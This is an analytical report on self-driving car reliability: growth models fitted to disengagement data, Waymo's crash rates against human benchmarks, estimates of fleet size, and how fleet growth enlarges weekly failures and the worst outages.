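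In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) says that faulty repairs produce a "saw-tooth" pattern of failure rates. The long-term upper limit on the failure rate can still hold if the increases are small. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a single bad repair can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

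New cities change how often the cars encounter each fault. In a hardware example from the National Research Council, engineers test a system in the cold, repair what fails, and then test it in the heat. The system may fail more often than before, although it now has fewer faults.

Bishop calculates how far the ceiling could rise. He assumes that faults are spread evenly through the code and that each causes failures in proportion to how often its part of the code runs. His example has three blocks of equal length, one that always runs and two alternatives. During testing, one alternative runs 99% of the time and the other 1%. If later use divides evenly between them, the ceiling rises about 17-fold, almost entirely because of the block that rarely ran during testing. The same rise would give the 1,000-fault fleet a ceiling of one failure per 32,000 miles.

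In the reverse case, where the two alternatives ran equally often in testing, a later shift to 99% and 1% would not raise the ceiling. A company that plans to expand therefore gains more from varied driving than from the same number of miles on familiar streets. The 17-fold figure does not apply directly to a neural network, which runs much the same code whatever the camera records. An analyst would have to count driving situations, such as heavy rain or tram crossings, instead of blocks of code.

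The ceiling falls again as the cars drive in the new conditions and engineers repair what fails. Bishop presents field data from a commercial teleswitch, a type of remotely controlled switch. Its reliability dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years of use, which he suggests was when trials ended and full operation began, and then grew again.

### Growth models fitted to self-driving test cars

Two research teams have tested reliability growth models on California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars. These reports cover cars with a test driver, and the results depend partly on when that driver chooses to take over.

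In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) studied 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, they used eight growth models to forecast the median distance to the next one from the record so far, and then compared the forecasts with what happened.

If a model is well calibrated, 10% of the actual gaps should be shorter than its predicted 10th percentile, 20% shorter than its predicted 20th percentile, and so on. Most of the models failed this test. Some, including Goel–Okumoto, were consistently too optimistic, and others were consistently too pessimistic. The Musa–Okumoto model, in which the rate falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, had the least bias.

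The team next recalibrated each model using its past errors. If 70% of past gaps had been shorter than a model's median forecasts, the model had been too optimistic, and recalibration would shorten its later forecasts. Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, although it made Musa–Okumoto slightly more pessimistic. Goel–Okumoto remained an optimistic outlier and was generally less accurate than four other models after the 400th disengagement. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

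This is good evidence that a growth model can forecast a fairly frequent event, provided that someone keeps checking it. It also supports the suspicion that models in which the faults run out give overly optimistic forecasts for driving software. But the reports gave only monthly totals, so the team scattered each month's disengagements at random over that month's miles. They repeated this with new random positions to test whether the results depended on the placement. The scattering removed any sign of days when many cars had trouble together.

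Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) had better data for *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, because companies started to report the exact date of each disengagement from December 2017. They compared four companies over the following two years. Their model multiplies each company's disengagement rate per thousand miles, which can change from day to day, by the distance each car drove. They fitted three standard growth curves and a flexible curve that can follow almost any pattern. They also randomly reweighted the cars thousands of times to see how much the results depended on a few of them.

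| Company | Cars | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Rate per thousand miles at the start | Rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | About 0.1 | About 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | About 0.2 | About 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | About 10 | About 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

Waymo's disengagement rate halved and Cruise's fell by three-quarters. The results for the two smaller companies, Pony AI and Zoox, are much less certain. Pony AI appears to have improved a hundredfold, but all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about 10 miles a day. Of the standard curves, a flat line fit Zoox's data best, but with only 58 events from 32 cars, a moderate improvement could easily go undetected.

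The two studies agree fairly well about Waymo. A median gap of 7,000 to 8,000 miles between disengagements implies an average of roughly 10,000 to 11,500 if disengagements occur at random. Hong and colleagues' totals give an average of 12,100 miles.

They also found almost no difference between cars in the same fleet after accounting for mileage, as one would expect if the cars all run much the same software. But all the models fitted to these data, including theirs, treat disengagements as independent events, so none would predict that a hundred cars might stop within minutes of each other.

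By November 2019, Cruise had about the same disengagement rate as Waymo. That rate gave no warning of the lost connections that stopped its cars together in 2022, because test drivers' records contain little information about servers that have not yet failed.

Hong and colleagues hoped to repeat the analysis for driverless cars once enough data existed, but access to data has been the main obstacle. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, found that reliability data on AI systems were still scarce because companies treat them as proprietary. The self-driving studies they describe rely on the same disengagement reports or on simulation. California's records of stoppages would suit these models well if the records were public.

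### Why a good trend does not prove a very low failure rate

Zhao and colleagues recommend growth models for planning road tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. A safety decision depends on the forecast for the car after its latest update, but that update may have broken the trend, and the model would not reflect this until the next failure. A follow-up paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), adds that better software may make test drivers less alert, so disengagements could fall partly because the drivers miss dangerous situations.

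Another way to estimate reliability is to count miles driven without a failure. If a car has a failure rate of p per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. From this rate, the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe.

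That approach leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge, but it normally requires a prior, a complete statement of how likely each possible failure rate is. Nobody has grounds for that much detail, and when failures are rare, the invented details can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the statements an assessor can defend, and from the priors that fit them, it uses the one least favourable to the claim of safety.

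Suppose that, before any road test, an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver, but can say nothing about the remaining 10%. If the fleet then has no fatalities, the least favourable prior places the 90% exactly at that goal and the 10% just above the human fatality rate, where a bad car is hardest to detect. The odds in favour of safety start at 9 to 1 and rise with each fatality-free mile, reaching the 19 to 1 needed for 95% confidence after 69 million miles. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the fleet needs 476 million miles, far more than in the RAND calculation.

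The method avoids hidden optimistic assumptions, but the reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million comes entirely from the initial 90% belief. Zhao and colleagues call justifying such strong beliefs for self-driving cars an unsolved problem. A separate safety system simple enough for engineers to verify would help justify them. Fatalities also increase the required mileage steeply. After 43 deaths, showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by the classical method.

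Software updates and expansion to new cities are difficult to assess here too. Suppose a company replaces the software that drove those 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles to support the same claim. An assessor who is 99% confident needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million. The same figures apply to unchanged software in a new city. At four million miles a week, 19 million miles takes nearly five weeks and 170 million takes about ten months. The company could release several more versions in that time, so its evidence would always be about software it had already replaced.

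Ordinary stalls are frequent enough that an operator can measure their rate directly, without a model of reliability growth. To show with 95% confidence that cars need retrieval less than once per 100,000 miles, a fleet has to drive about 300,000 miles without a retrieval. A fleet that drives four million miles a week covers that distance in about half a day.

Fleet-wide outages are much harder to rule out, because a million cars may drive many uneventful miles without encountering a server failure or blackout. Bishop and Bloomfield compare their own formula with one from Littlewood and Strigini for a system known only to have run without failure for a period T. Under the latter, the chance of surviving a further period t is T / (T + t). An operator with one year free of fleet-wide outages would have an even chance of going another year without one and a one-in-four chance of going another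 three. Knowledge of the design could improve those odds, but a growing fleet or a new dependency on a shared server could worsen them.

The relevant measure of a fleet's exposure to blackouts is the number it has been through. An operator would need 29 large blackouts in a row without a serious jam to show with 95% confidence that its fleet would get through at least nine out of ten without blocking the streets.

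## What the driving record shows as miles accumulate

Crash data provide the best evidence of long-term trends in driverless cars. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can use federal crash reports to calculate its crash rate and see whether it falls as the cars drive more miles. These reports omit most stalls because stalls rarely cause a collision.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

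Waymo publishes its comparison on its Safety Impact Hub website, which it updates about every three months. It counts crashes in which a driverless Waymo, moving or stopped, hit something or was hit, regardless of fault. The three main outcomes are an injury of any kind, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and a serious injury or death. One crash can count under all three.

Waymo then estimates how many such crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It uses police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the 32% that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police, which raises the human rate by about 47%. It makes no such correction for the other two outcomes.

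### From 7.1 million to 271 million miles

Waymo's researchers published their first large comparison with human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The first release on the hub covered 22.2 million miles up to June 2024, according to a Verge article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that this release showed 73% fewer injury crashes and 48% fewer police-reported crashes.

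By January 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million rider-only miles, enough to compare crash rates by type. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found statistically significant reductions, relative to human drivers, in injury crashes and crashes in which an airbag deployed. Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists.

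The table gives the later releases. The June 2025 figures come from EVMagz, and the others from successive versions of the hub. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of Waymo crashes. They leave out uncertainty in the human rate, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Data up to | Million miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
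|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 | 91% | 79% | Not given |
| September 2025 | 127 | 90% (71–98) | 82% (75–87) | 81% (77–85) |
| December 2025 | 171 | 92% (77–98) | 83% (77–87) | 82% (78–85) |
| March 2026 | 221 | 94% (82–99) | 82% (77–86) | 82% (79–85) |
| June 2026 | 271 | 95% (85–99) | 82% (77–85) | 82% (79–85) |

Waymo's crash rate is far below its estimate for human drivers in every release. The table is much less useful for judging whether Waymo's cars are improving, because each row includes all the miles in the rows above it.

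### Subtracting one release from the next

A cumulative average is slow to reflect recent changes. Waymo drove about 51 million of its 271 million miles between April and June 2026. If its injury crash rate had doubled in those three months, the reduction in the last row would have been 78% instead of 82%, a difference a reader could easily mistake for noise.

Subtracting each release from the next isolates the new miles. The hub gives the number of crashes avoided and the percentage reduction, and from these one can work out how many crashes Waymo had. For airbag crashes, the more severe of the two outcomes here, the steps are:

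1. Up to June 2026, Waymo had 357 fewer crashes than expected, a reduction of 81.68%. The expected number was therefore 357 / 0.8168 = 437, and Waymo had 437 − 357 = 80.
2. Up to March, Waymo had 305 fewer, a reduction of 82.23%. That makes 371 expected crashes and 66 actual ones.
3. Waymo therefore had 14 new airbag crashes in 50.7 million new miles, or 0.28 per million.

For injury crashes, most of which are minor, the same method gives 183 crashes up to June and 156 up to March. The difference is 27, or 0.53 per million miles. The table shows the same calculation with the hub's figures for December and September 2025.

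| Period | Million miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 | 39 | 0.31 |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 | 9 | 0.21 |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 | 34 | 0.68 | 18 | 0.36 |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 | 27 | 0.53 | 14 | 0.28 |

The airbag rate rose by about 75% from one quarter to the next and then fell, but with so few crashes, swings like this can easily happen by chance. The first quarter of 2026 also includes all of Waymo's earlier driving in Atlanta, which was added to the comparison in that release. Without Atlanta, that quarter's injury rate would be 0.65 and its airbag rate 0.38.

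Combining the last three periods gives a steadier estimate of Waymo's injury crash rate, 0.62 per million miles (89 crashes in 144 million miles). That is about a sixth lower than before October 2025, but the data are compatible with anything from a 37% fall to a 12% rise. The airbag rate fell by about 7%, which is even harder to distinguish from no change.

Some of the fall in injury crashes probably came from easier driving. Based on the hub's figures, human drivers would have had about 3.6 injury crashes per million of the new miles, compared with 4.0 per million of the old ones. Waymo had 83% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the new miles and 81% fewer on the old ones. For airbag crashes, the reduction was 82% on both. Relative to human drivers, Waymo's crash rate has therefore held roughly steady since autumn 2025, with at most a modest improvement. The latest quarter's figures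 may also worsen slightly as late injury reports arrive. Waymo's release notes describe one crash that was reclassified as an injury crash after the company revised its report.

### An earlier improvement

The rate probably fell more before then, although changes in method make this harder to see. In October 2024, Waymo began to weight its human benchmark by neighbourhood, which raised the expected injury rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. That change alone would have turned the original 73% reduction into about 79%.

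Waymo also changed its definition of an injury crash in the same release, which had the opposite effect. Its staff read the crash descriptions and added cases in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity. These and two other corrections added six injury crashes to the count up to June 2024. Judging from the original 73%, Waymo had previously counted about 18, so the new total was about 24, or 1.1 per million miles. Over the next 105 million miles, up to September 2025, it had about 70 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million. The estimate for the first period is rough, and the fall is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

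Crash rates also fell in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read company reports of 977 separate incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had been an ordinary one. Waymo's rate of such crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the human rate hardly changed. Its rate of injury crashes fell from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles, but the injury rates are based on only about six crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024.

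Waymo's crash rate appears to have fallen substantially in its first tens of millions of driverless miles and levelled off since. Most models of reliability growth predict that improvement will slow in this way. But Waymo also moved into harder cities during those years, and its results combine many software versions. The company says, correctly, that dividing the miles more finely would reduce statistical power, but with more than 50 million miles a quarter, an annual comparison should now be feasible.

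### Whether crashes have become milder

The number of serious-injury crashes stayed at three in all four releases from September 2025 to June 2026, so Waymo apparently had none in its latest 144 million miles. This is weak evidence of improvement, because even at a constant underlying rate there would be about a 10% chance of all three falling in the first 127 million miles. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time, so a recent serious crash may be missing from the count.

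The ratio of airbag crashes to injury crashes has changed little. There were 41 airbag crashes for every 100 injury crashes up to September 2025, and 46 afterwards.

The mildest collisions seem to have become a smaller part of the total. Up to September 2025, 45% of Waymo's reported crashes changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph. By June 2026, the cumulative share had fallen to 41%. The most likely explanation is that, since June 2025, federal rules no longer require companies to report some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage.

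That change also led Waymo to drop its comparison of crashes of all severities with its human benchmark. It had already removed police-reported crashes from the main page because California's police records miss many collisions without injuries. Both decisions are defensible, since a poor benchmark can mislead, but they leave the public with less evidence about minor collisions, which happen often enough to show a change in the cars quickly.

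### New and established cities

If experience on local streets mattered a lot, Waymo's crash rate should be highest in the cities where it has driven least. The next table applies the subtraction method to each city. The human rate and the reduction cover Waymo's whole record in that city up to June 2026.

| City | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles, to September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 | Human rate | Reduction |
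|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | Not included | 0.81 (all miles) | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate is not clearly higher in new cities. Austin's recent rate is about the same as the Bay Area's, and Atlanta's is slightly below that of Los Angeles, where Waymo has driven nearly eight times as far. Atlanta's rate is based on only seven crashes, so the true rate could be half or double the measured one.

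Waymo's rate fell most in the Bay Area. Between the September and December releases, Waymo changed its name for this area from "San Francisco" to "San Francisco Bay Area". The human rate also fell, from 7.9 per million miles before to about 5.6 on the new miles. More suburban driving would explain the lower human rate and would account for over half of Waymo's own improvement there.

Early results from a new city can be misleading. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers in every city except Austin, where it was 3% higher. The Austin figure came from two crashes in just over half a million miles. Twenty million miles later, Waymo's injury rate in Austin was 84% below its human benchmark.

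The comparison covers only five of Waymo's cities and excludes the newest ones. Waymo also chooses when to start service in a city and how quickly to expand there, so its success in Atlanta would not guarantee the same result for a company that entered with less testing.

### Who caused the crashes

Waymo does not assign blame on its hub, because fault is a legal question, but the IIHS researchers judged what mainly caused each crash. Of the 64 crashes that involved a driverless Waymo and were serious enough to report to the police, they considered the Waymo the main contributor in five and possibly the main contributor in another five. They attributed the remaining 54 mainly to other road users or to the circumstances. The Waymo was standing still in 28 of the 64.

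At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash. The evidence is a weak point because companies write the crash descriptions, often black out parts of them, and have an interest in describing the other driver's mistakes more fully than their own cars'.

Unexpected stops are most likely to cause rear-end crashes, the type in which Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and its rate is 48% below the human rate, compared with 96% below for intersection crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind only 40% less often, and that result is compatible with no difference.

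In response to concerns about unexpected stops, Waymo says its data already include any resulting collision with one of its cars. That is correct, and the totals do not suggest that its cars are hit from behind more often than others. But the data do not show how many of the 88 crashes followed an unnecessary stop. They also omit collisions between other vehicles that swerve or brake to avoid a stopped Waymo, because the hub counts only crashes that involve contact with a Waymo.

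### Collisions and complaints in California

California's quarterly filings offer a partial check on the federal data. Waymo drove under half a million miles a month with passengers in the state in mid-2024 and nearly five million in September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*.

In the last quarter of 2025, the collision rate in these filings rose and the complaint rate fell, but federal data show no matching rise in severe crashes. Waymo's airbag rate across all its cities was unusually low that quarter. The additional collisions may have been minor. IIHS judged that 78% of the crashes it studied were too slight for a reasonable person to report, so minor collisions can make up most of a crash count. California's mix of streets may also have changed, and one quarter of data is too little to establish a trend.

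### Other companies

A fair comparison between companies is mostly impossible. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies other than Waymo do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Tesla cannot be compared for this reason, and also because some of its cars carry safety monitors who can prevent a crash. IIHS counted ten potentially police-reportable crashes for Zoox from 2021 to 2024, but without mileage that number could reflect a good record or a poor one. Apollo Go operates outside the American reporting system.

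San Francisco's transportation authority put Cruise's driverless mileage in the city at about 3 million in September 2023. IIHS counted 32 potentially police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars there before the service ended that October. Even if Cruise had reached 4 million miles by then, its rate would have been about eight crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate in San Francisco that year was 2.4 per million, based on six crashes. Cruise drove mainly in the dense city and often at night, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference between the companies, so one company's crash record is a poor guide to another's, even in the same city.

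### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses the human benchmark against which the public judges its cars. For the San Francisco area, Waymo puts the injury crash rate for human drivers at 6.71 per million miles, while IIHS puts it at 1.27. The IIHS rate is an average for a whole urban area and counts only crashes in police records. Waymo's rate focuses on the busy districts where its cars drive and includes an estimate of unreported crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable in principle, but nobody knows how accurate the estimate of unreported crashes is for a particular city.

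Waymo still has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers against a much less favourable benchmark. Human drivers had 1.49 reported injury crashes per million miles across all the cities in the IIHS study. Waymo's own figure of 0.67 is 55% lower, even though it includes injuries that people only alleged. The IIHS comparison, which treated severity the same way for both groups, found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer with injuries. Waymo publishes its data, so other researchers can test different analytical choices.

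Average human drivers may be too easy a standard, since they include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) argues that newer cars driven by humans would be harder to beat. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re made such a comparison using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers in general. Waymo can't yet be compared with sober, attentive drivers because nobody has a good count of the miles people drive in that state.

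Many Waymos travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. This makes Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better, but it cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag crashes are also down 82%.

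Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and they would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, but its three serious-injury crashes include any fatal ones, so it had at most three fatal crashes unless some remain in the "unknown" category. Waymo also points to a simulation of real fatal crashes. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and avoided 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about familiar dangers, but it can't reveal new ways a driverless car might kill someone.

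Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo replies that its benchmark comes from the same areas. That makes the comparison fair for those roads but does not extend it to others. Freeways are the most important gap, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets and about 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data happened on freeways. The hub therefore provides no evidence that the cars are safe on freeways, where some entered closed lanes in 2026.

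## How fleet growth changes the number and size of outages

Waymo's crash rate fell early on and has been roughly level since, but the company keeps adding cars. As a fleet grows, its failures per mile can fall while the number of failures per week and the size of its worst outage both increase.

### How many cars Waymo has had

Waymo seldom publishes the size of its fleet, but its recall filings give the number of cars each defect affects. Most of its recalls cover every car that can drive without a person inside. ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*, for instance, reports that the 672 cars recalled in June 2024 were the entire fleet. The table combines the filings with a figure from Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025). It lists the date each figure applies to, which can be months before the filing.

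| Date | Cars | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 444 | Recall of February 2024 (NHTSA) | Cars capable of driverless operation |
| June 2024 | 672 | Recall of June 2024 (NHTSA) | The same |
| Late 2024 | 1,212 | Recall of May 2025 (NHTSA) | The same |
| May 2025 | Over 1,500 | Waymo | Commercial fleet in four areas |
| Autumn 2025 | 3,067 | Recall of December 2025 (NHTSA) | Driverless-capable cars with the fifth-generation system |
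| April 2026 | 3,791 | Recall of May 2026 (NHTSA) | Driverless-capable cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system |
| May 2026 | 3,871 | Recall of June 2026 (NHTSA) | Fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Recalls of November 2026 (Rivers) | Apparently the whole fleet, both generations |

Several press figures conflict with this series. A New York Times article in The Star put the fleet at about 700 cars in early 2025 and nearly 4,000 in August 2026, more than a fivefold increase. But Waymo already had 1,212 driverless-capable cars by late 2024, so the fleet had roughly tripled by August 2026. The figure of 700 was probably out of date or covered only part of the fleet.

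Waymo first acknowledged having more than 2,000 cars in September 2025, according to AutoConnectedCar's *When a Waymos Dives into a Creek All Robotaxis Get Recalled*, and in December Reuters reported more than 2,500. Both numbers are well below the 3,067 cars in the recall for that autumn, but they could still be correct, because "more than" gives only a minimum and a recall may include cars not yet carrying passengers.

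The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gives 3,871 cars for November 2026 instead of 4,488. Someone probably copied that number from the June recall, which lists exactly 3,871. It is also a poor baseline for growth because it leaves out the sixth-generation cars. The April and November figures are more comparable and show growth of 18% in seven months.

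City counts give a rough check on the total. Bloomberg's estimates for September 2026 include more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The minimums for the ten largest cities add up to 3,600, and several other cities have dozens of cars each.

The fleet grew about tenfold in three years, but growth has slowed. It multiplied by more than 2.5 in each of the first two years and by about 1.5 in the third. The plan Stumpf relayed also included 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. To reach that from 4,488, Waymo would have to add more cars in about six weeks than it added in the previous two years. The target of 20,000 by the end of 2027 would require faster growth than in any year so far.

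### Why weekly failures can rise while the rate falls

Let T be the total miles a fleet has driven. If that total grows exponentially, the miles driven each week are a constant fraction g of it:

miles per week = gT

In the power-law model of reliability growth, the failure rate falls as miles accumulate:

failures per mile = λβT^(β−1)

Multiplying the two gives

failures per week = gλβT^β

Since g, λ and β are constant, weekly failures rise in proportion to T^β. Faster learning (a lower β) slows the rise but cannot stop it while β is above zero.

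The next table uses β = 0.7 and a weekly mileage equal to 3% of the total. The starting failure rate is invented, but the growth is realistic for Waymo's early years. The company had driven just over 10 million driverless miles by February 2024, according to a copy of its statement in the AI Incident Database, and 96 million by June 2025, which is growth of about 3% a week.

| Total miles | Miles per week | Failures per million miles | Failures per week |
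|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.3 million | 20 | 6 |
| 100 million | 3 million | 10 | 30 |
| 1 billion | 30 million | 5 | 150 |

With each tenfold increase in miles, the failure rate per mile halves and the number of failures per week rises fivefold. The operator could truthfully say that its cars had become twice as reliable, even though a fire chief could find them in the way five times as often.

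The number of failures residents see depends on where the company adds the miles. If the fleet drives ten times as far in one city, that city has five times as many failures. If the company instead spreads the same miles evenly over ten cities, each has half as many failures as the first city did at the start. This assumes the cars are equally reliable everywhere.

### What would reverse the rise

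Weekly failures fall if the failure rate drops faster than weekly mileage grows. In the power-law model, this happens when

growth in weekly miles < (1 − β) × miles per week / total miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles and was adding about 3.9 million a week, or 1.4% of the total. If β were 0.7, weekly failures would fall as long as weekly mileage grew by less than about 0.4% a week, or 25% a year.

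Growth was below that limit for a while. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in each of the first two quarters of 2026, as El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) also reported. At that pace, the model predicts about 6% fewer failures per week in the second quarter. Injury crashes did fall, but there were too few to test the prediction.

Growth then resumed. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, puts Waymo's weekly mileage at 6 million by 24 November, about 50% more than in spring. With β = 0.7, that would mean about a third more failures per week. The fleet grew much less over the same period, so each car was apparently driving farther. An estimate based on fleet size alone would therefore understate the increase in ordinary failures.

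Faster repair can also bring weekly failures down. A fault keeps causing failures until engineers repair it, and a larger fleet has more failures in the same time. Suppose a fault causes one failure per million miles and takes eight weeks to repair. A fleet that drives 500,000 miles a week has four failures before the repair is complete, while one that drives four million has 32. The larger fleet's engineers would have to repair the fault in one week to keep the number at four.

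Eight weeks is a realistic estimate for repairing a whole fleet, since Waymo took that long to repair every car after the first known failure from its faulty school bus update. A temporary restriction can take effect much sooner. In the flood recall, Waymo limited its cars' operating domain on the day of the incident.

Koopman told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that the question was whether companies could fix problems as fast as they found them, The Next Web reported. He said they had not done so for floods and construction zones. Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again that October, which supports his point about construction zones.

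A steady operating domain would also help, because new streets and weather expose new faults. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, told the New York Times that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. If so, expansion should raise the failure rate less than it once did. The low crash rates in Austin and Atlanta are consistent with this claim, but they do not measure how often cars stall there.

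Restricting where driverless cars drive can delay the discovery of faults. Since Waymo stopped freeway trips in November 2026, its driverless cars can't enter closed freeway lanes. But Waymo also can't use those trips to find other freeway faults, some of which may appear only when the trips resume.

### How severity grows with the number of cars

A rough measure of an outage's severity is

cars affected × duration × importance of what they block

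The last factor can matter as much as the other two. In the San Francisco blackout, stopped Waymos held up an ambulance for about as long as they held up a Muni vehicle, but a patient may have needed the ambulance urgently.

An emergency tends to increase the number of stopped cars, the time needed to clear them, and the chance that each one blocks a fire engine or ambulance. San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 am on the day of the blackout, 58% more than on an average day, according to SFMTA, so more emergency vehicles were on the road. There were also more stopped cars to clear, and traffic slowed the crews who had to reach them.

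How long an outage lasts depends partly on how many cars stop, because crews can retrieve only a few at a time. In the following example, every stopped car needs retrieval, and each crew takes half an hour per car. Car-hours are the total time that all the cars spend obstructing traffic.

| Stranded cars | Crews | Time to clear all cars | Average wait | Car-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 3 hours | 1.75 hours | 105 |
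| 120 | 10 | 6 hours | 3.25 hours | 390 |
| 120 | 20 | 3 hours | 1.75 hours | 210 |

Doubling the number of stranded cars nearly quadruples the obstruction if the number of crews stays the same, but only doubles it if the company also doubles its crews. Hiring crews in proportion to the fleet therefore keeps each car's wait from growing, but more stranded cars still block the city's streets.

The severity formula is useful for thinking through an outage but not for scoring one precisely, because nobody has agreed on how many delayed bus passengers equal one delayed ambulance. The formula also gives every car the same weight, even though one car blocking a fire station's exit can do much more harm than a tenth car on a street that is already blocked.

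### Milder failures and a larger worst outage

Experience helps most with frequent failures. Engineers see thousands of ordinary stalls, so they can find the usual causes, and support staff get plenty of practice at clearing them. But a fault in a shared system may occur once a year or less, and, as in the beta-factor model, improving the individual cars doesn't prevent it. When such a fault occurs, it stops more cars if the fleet has grown.

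In this example, an invented fleet grows from 500 to 5,000 cars. Ordinary stalls follow the power law with β = 0.7, and staff learn to clear them faster. Once a year, a shared fault stops a fifth of the fleet for an hour.

| | 500 cars | 5,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stalls per year | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Length of an ordinary stall | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Car-hours lost to ordinary stalls | 167 | 333 |
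| Cars stopped by the shared fault | 100 | 1,000 |
| Car-hours lost to the shared fault | 100 | 1,000 |
| Median length of all stops | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average length of all stops | 14.5 minutes | 13.3 minutes |

The median and average stops become shorter, but the worst outage becomes ten times as large and causes three-quarters of the year's obstruction, up from 37%. An agency that looked only at typical stops would conclude that the service had become less disruptive.

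The largest possible outage depends on the type of fault. A blackout or a crowd can stop only the cars in one place, so the limit is roughly the size of the local fleet. During the December 2025 blackout, 829 of about 1,000 Waymos in San Francisco drove through the affected area at some point. The same share of the 1,200 cars there in September 2026 would be about 1,000. A failed server that every city depends on could stop every car on the road nationwide.

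When Waymo adds a city, it raises the nationwide limit but not the limit in San Francisco. Spreading cars over more cities therefore makes a fleet less vulnerable to local events than packing more cars into one city. It does not protect against a failure of shared servers unless the company also divides those servers between cities. Waymo has not said how it divides its servers, so outsiders cannot estimate how much of the fleet one failure would stop.

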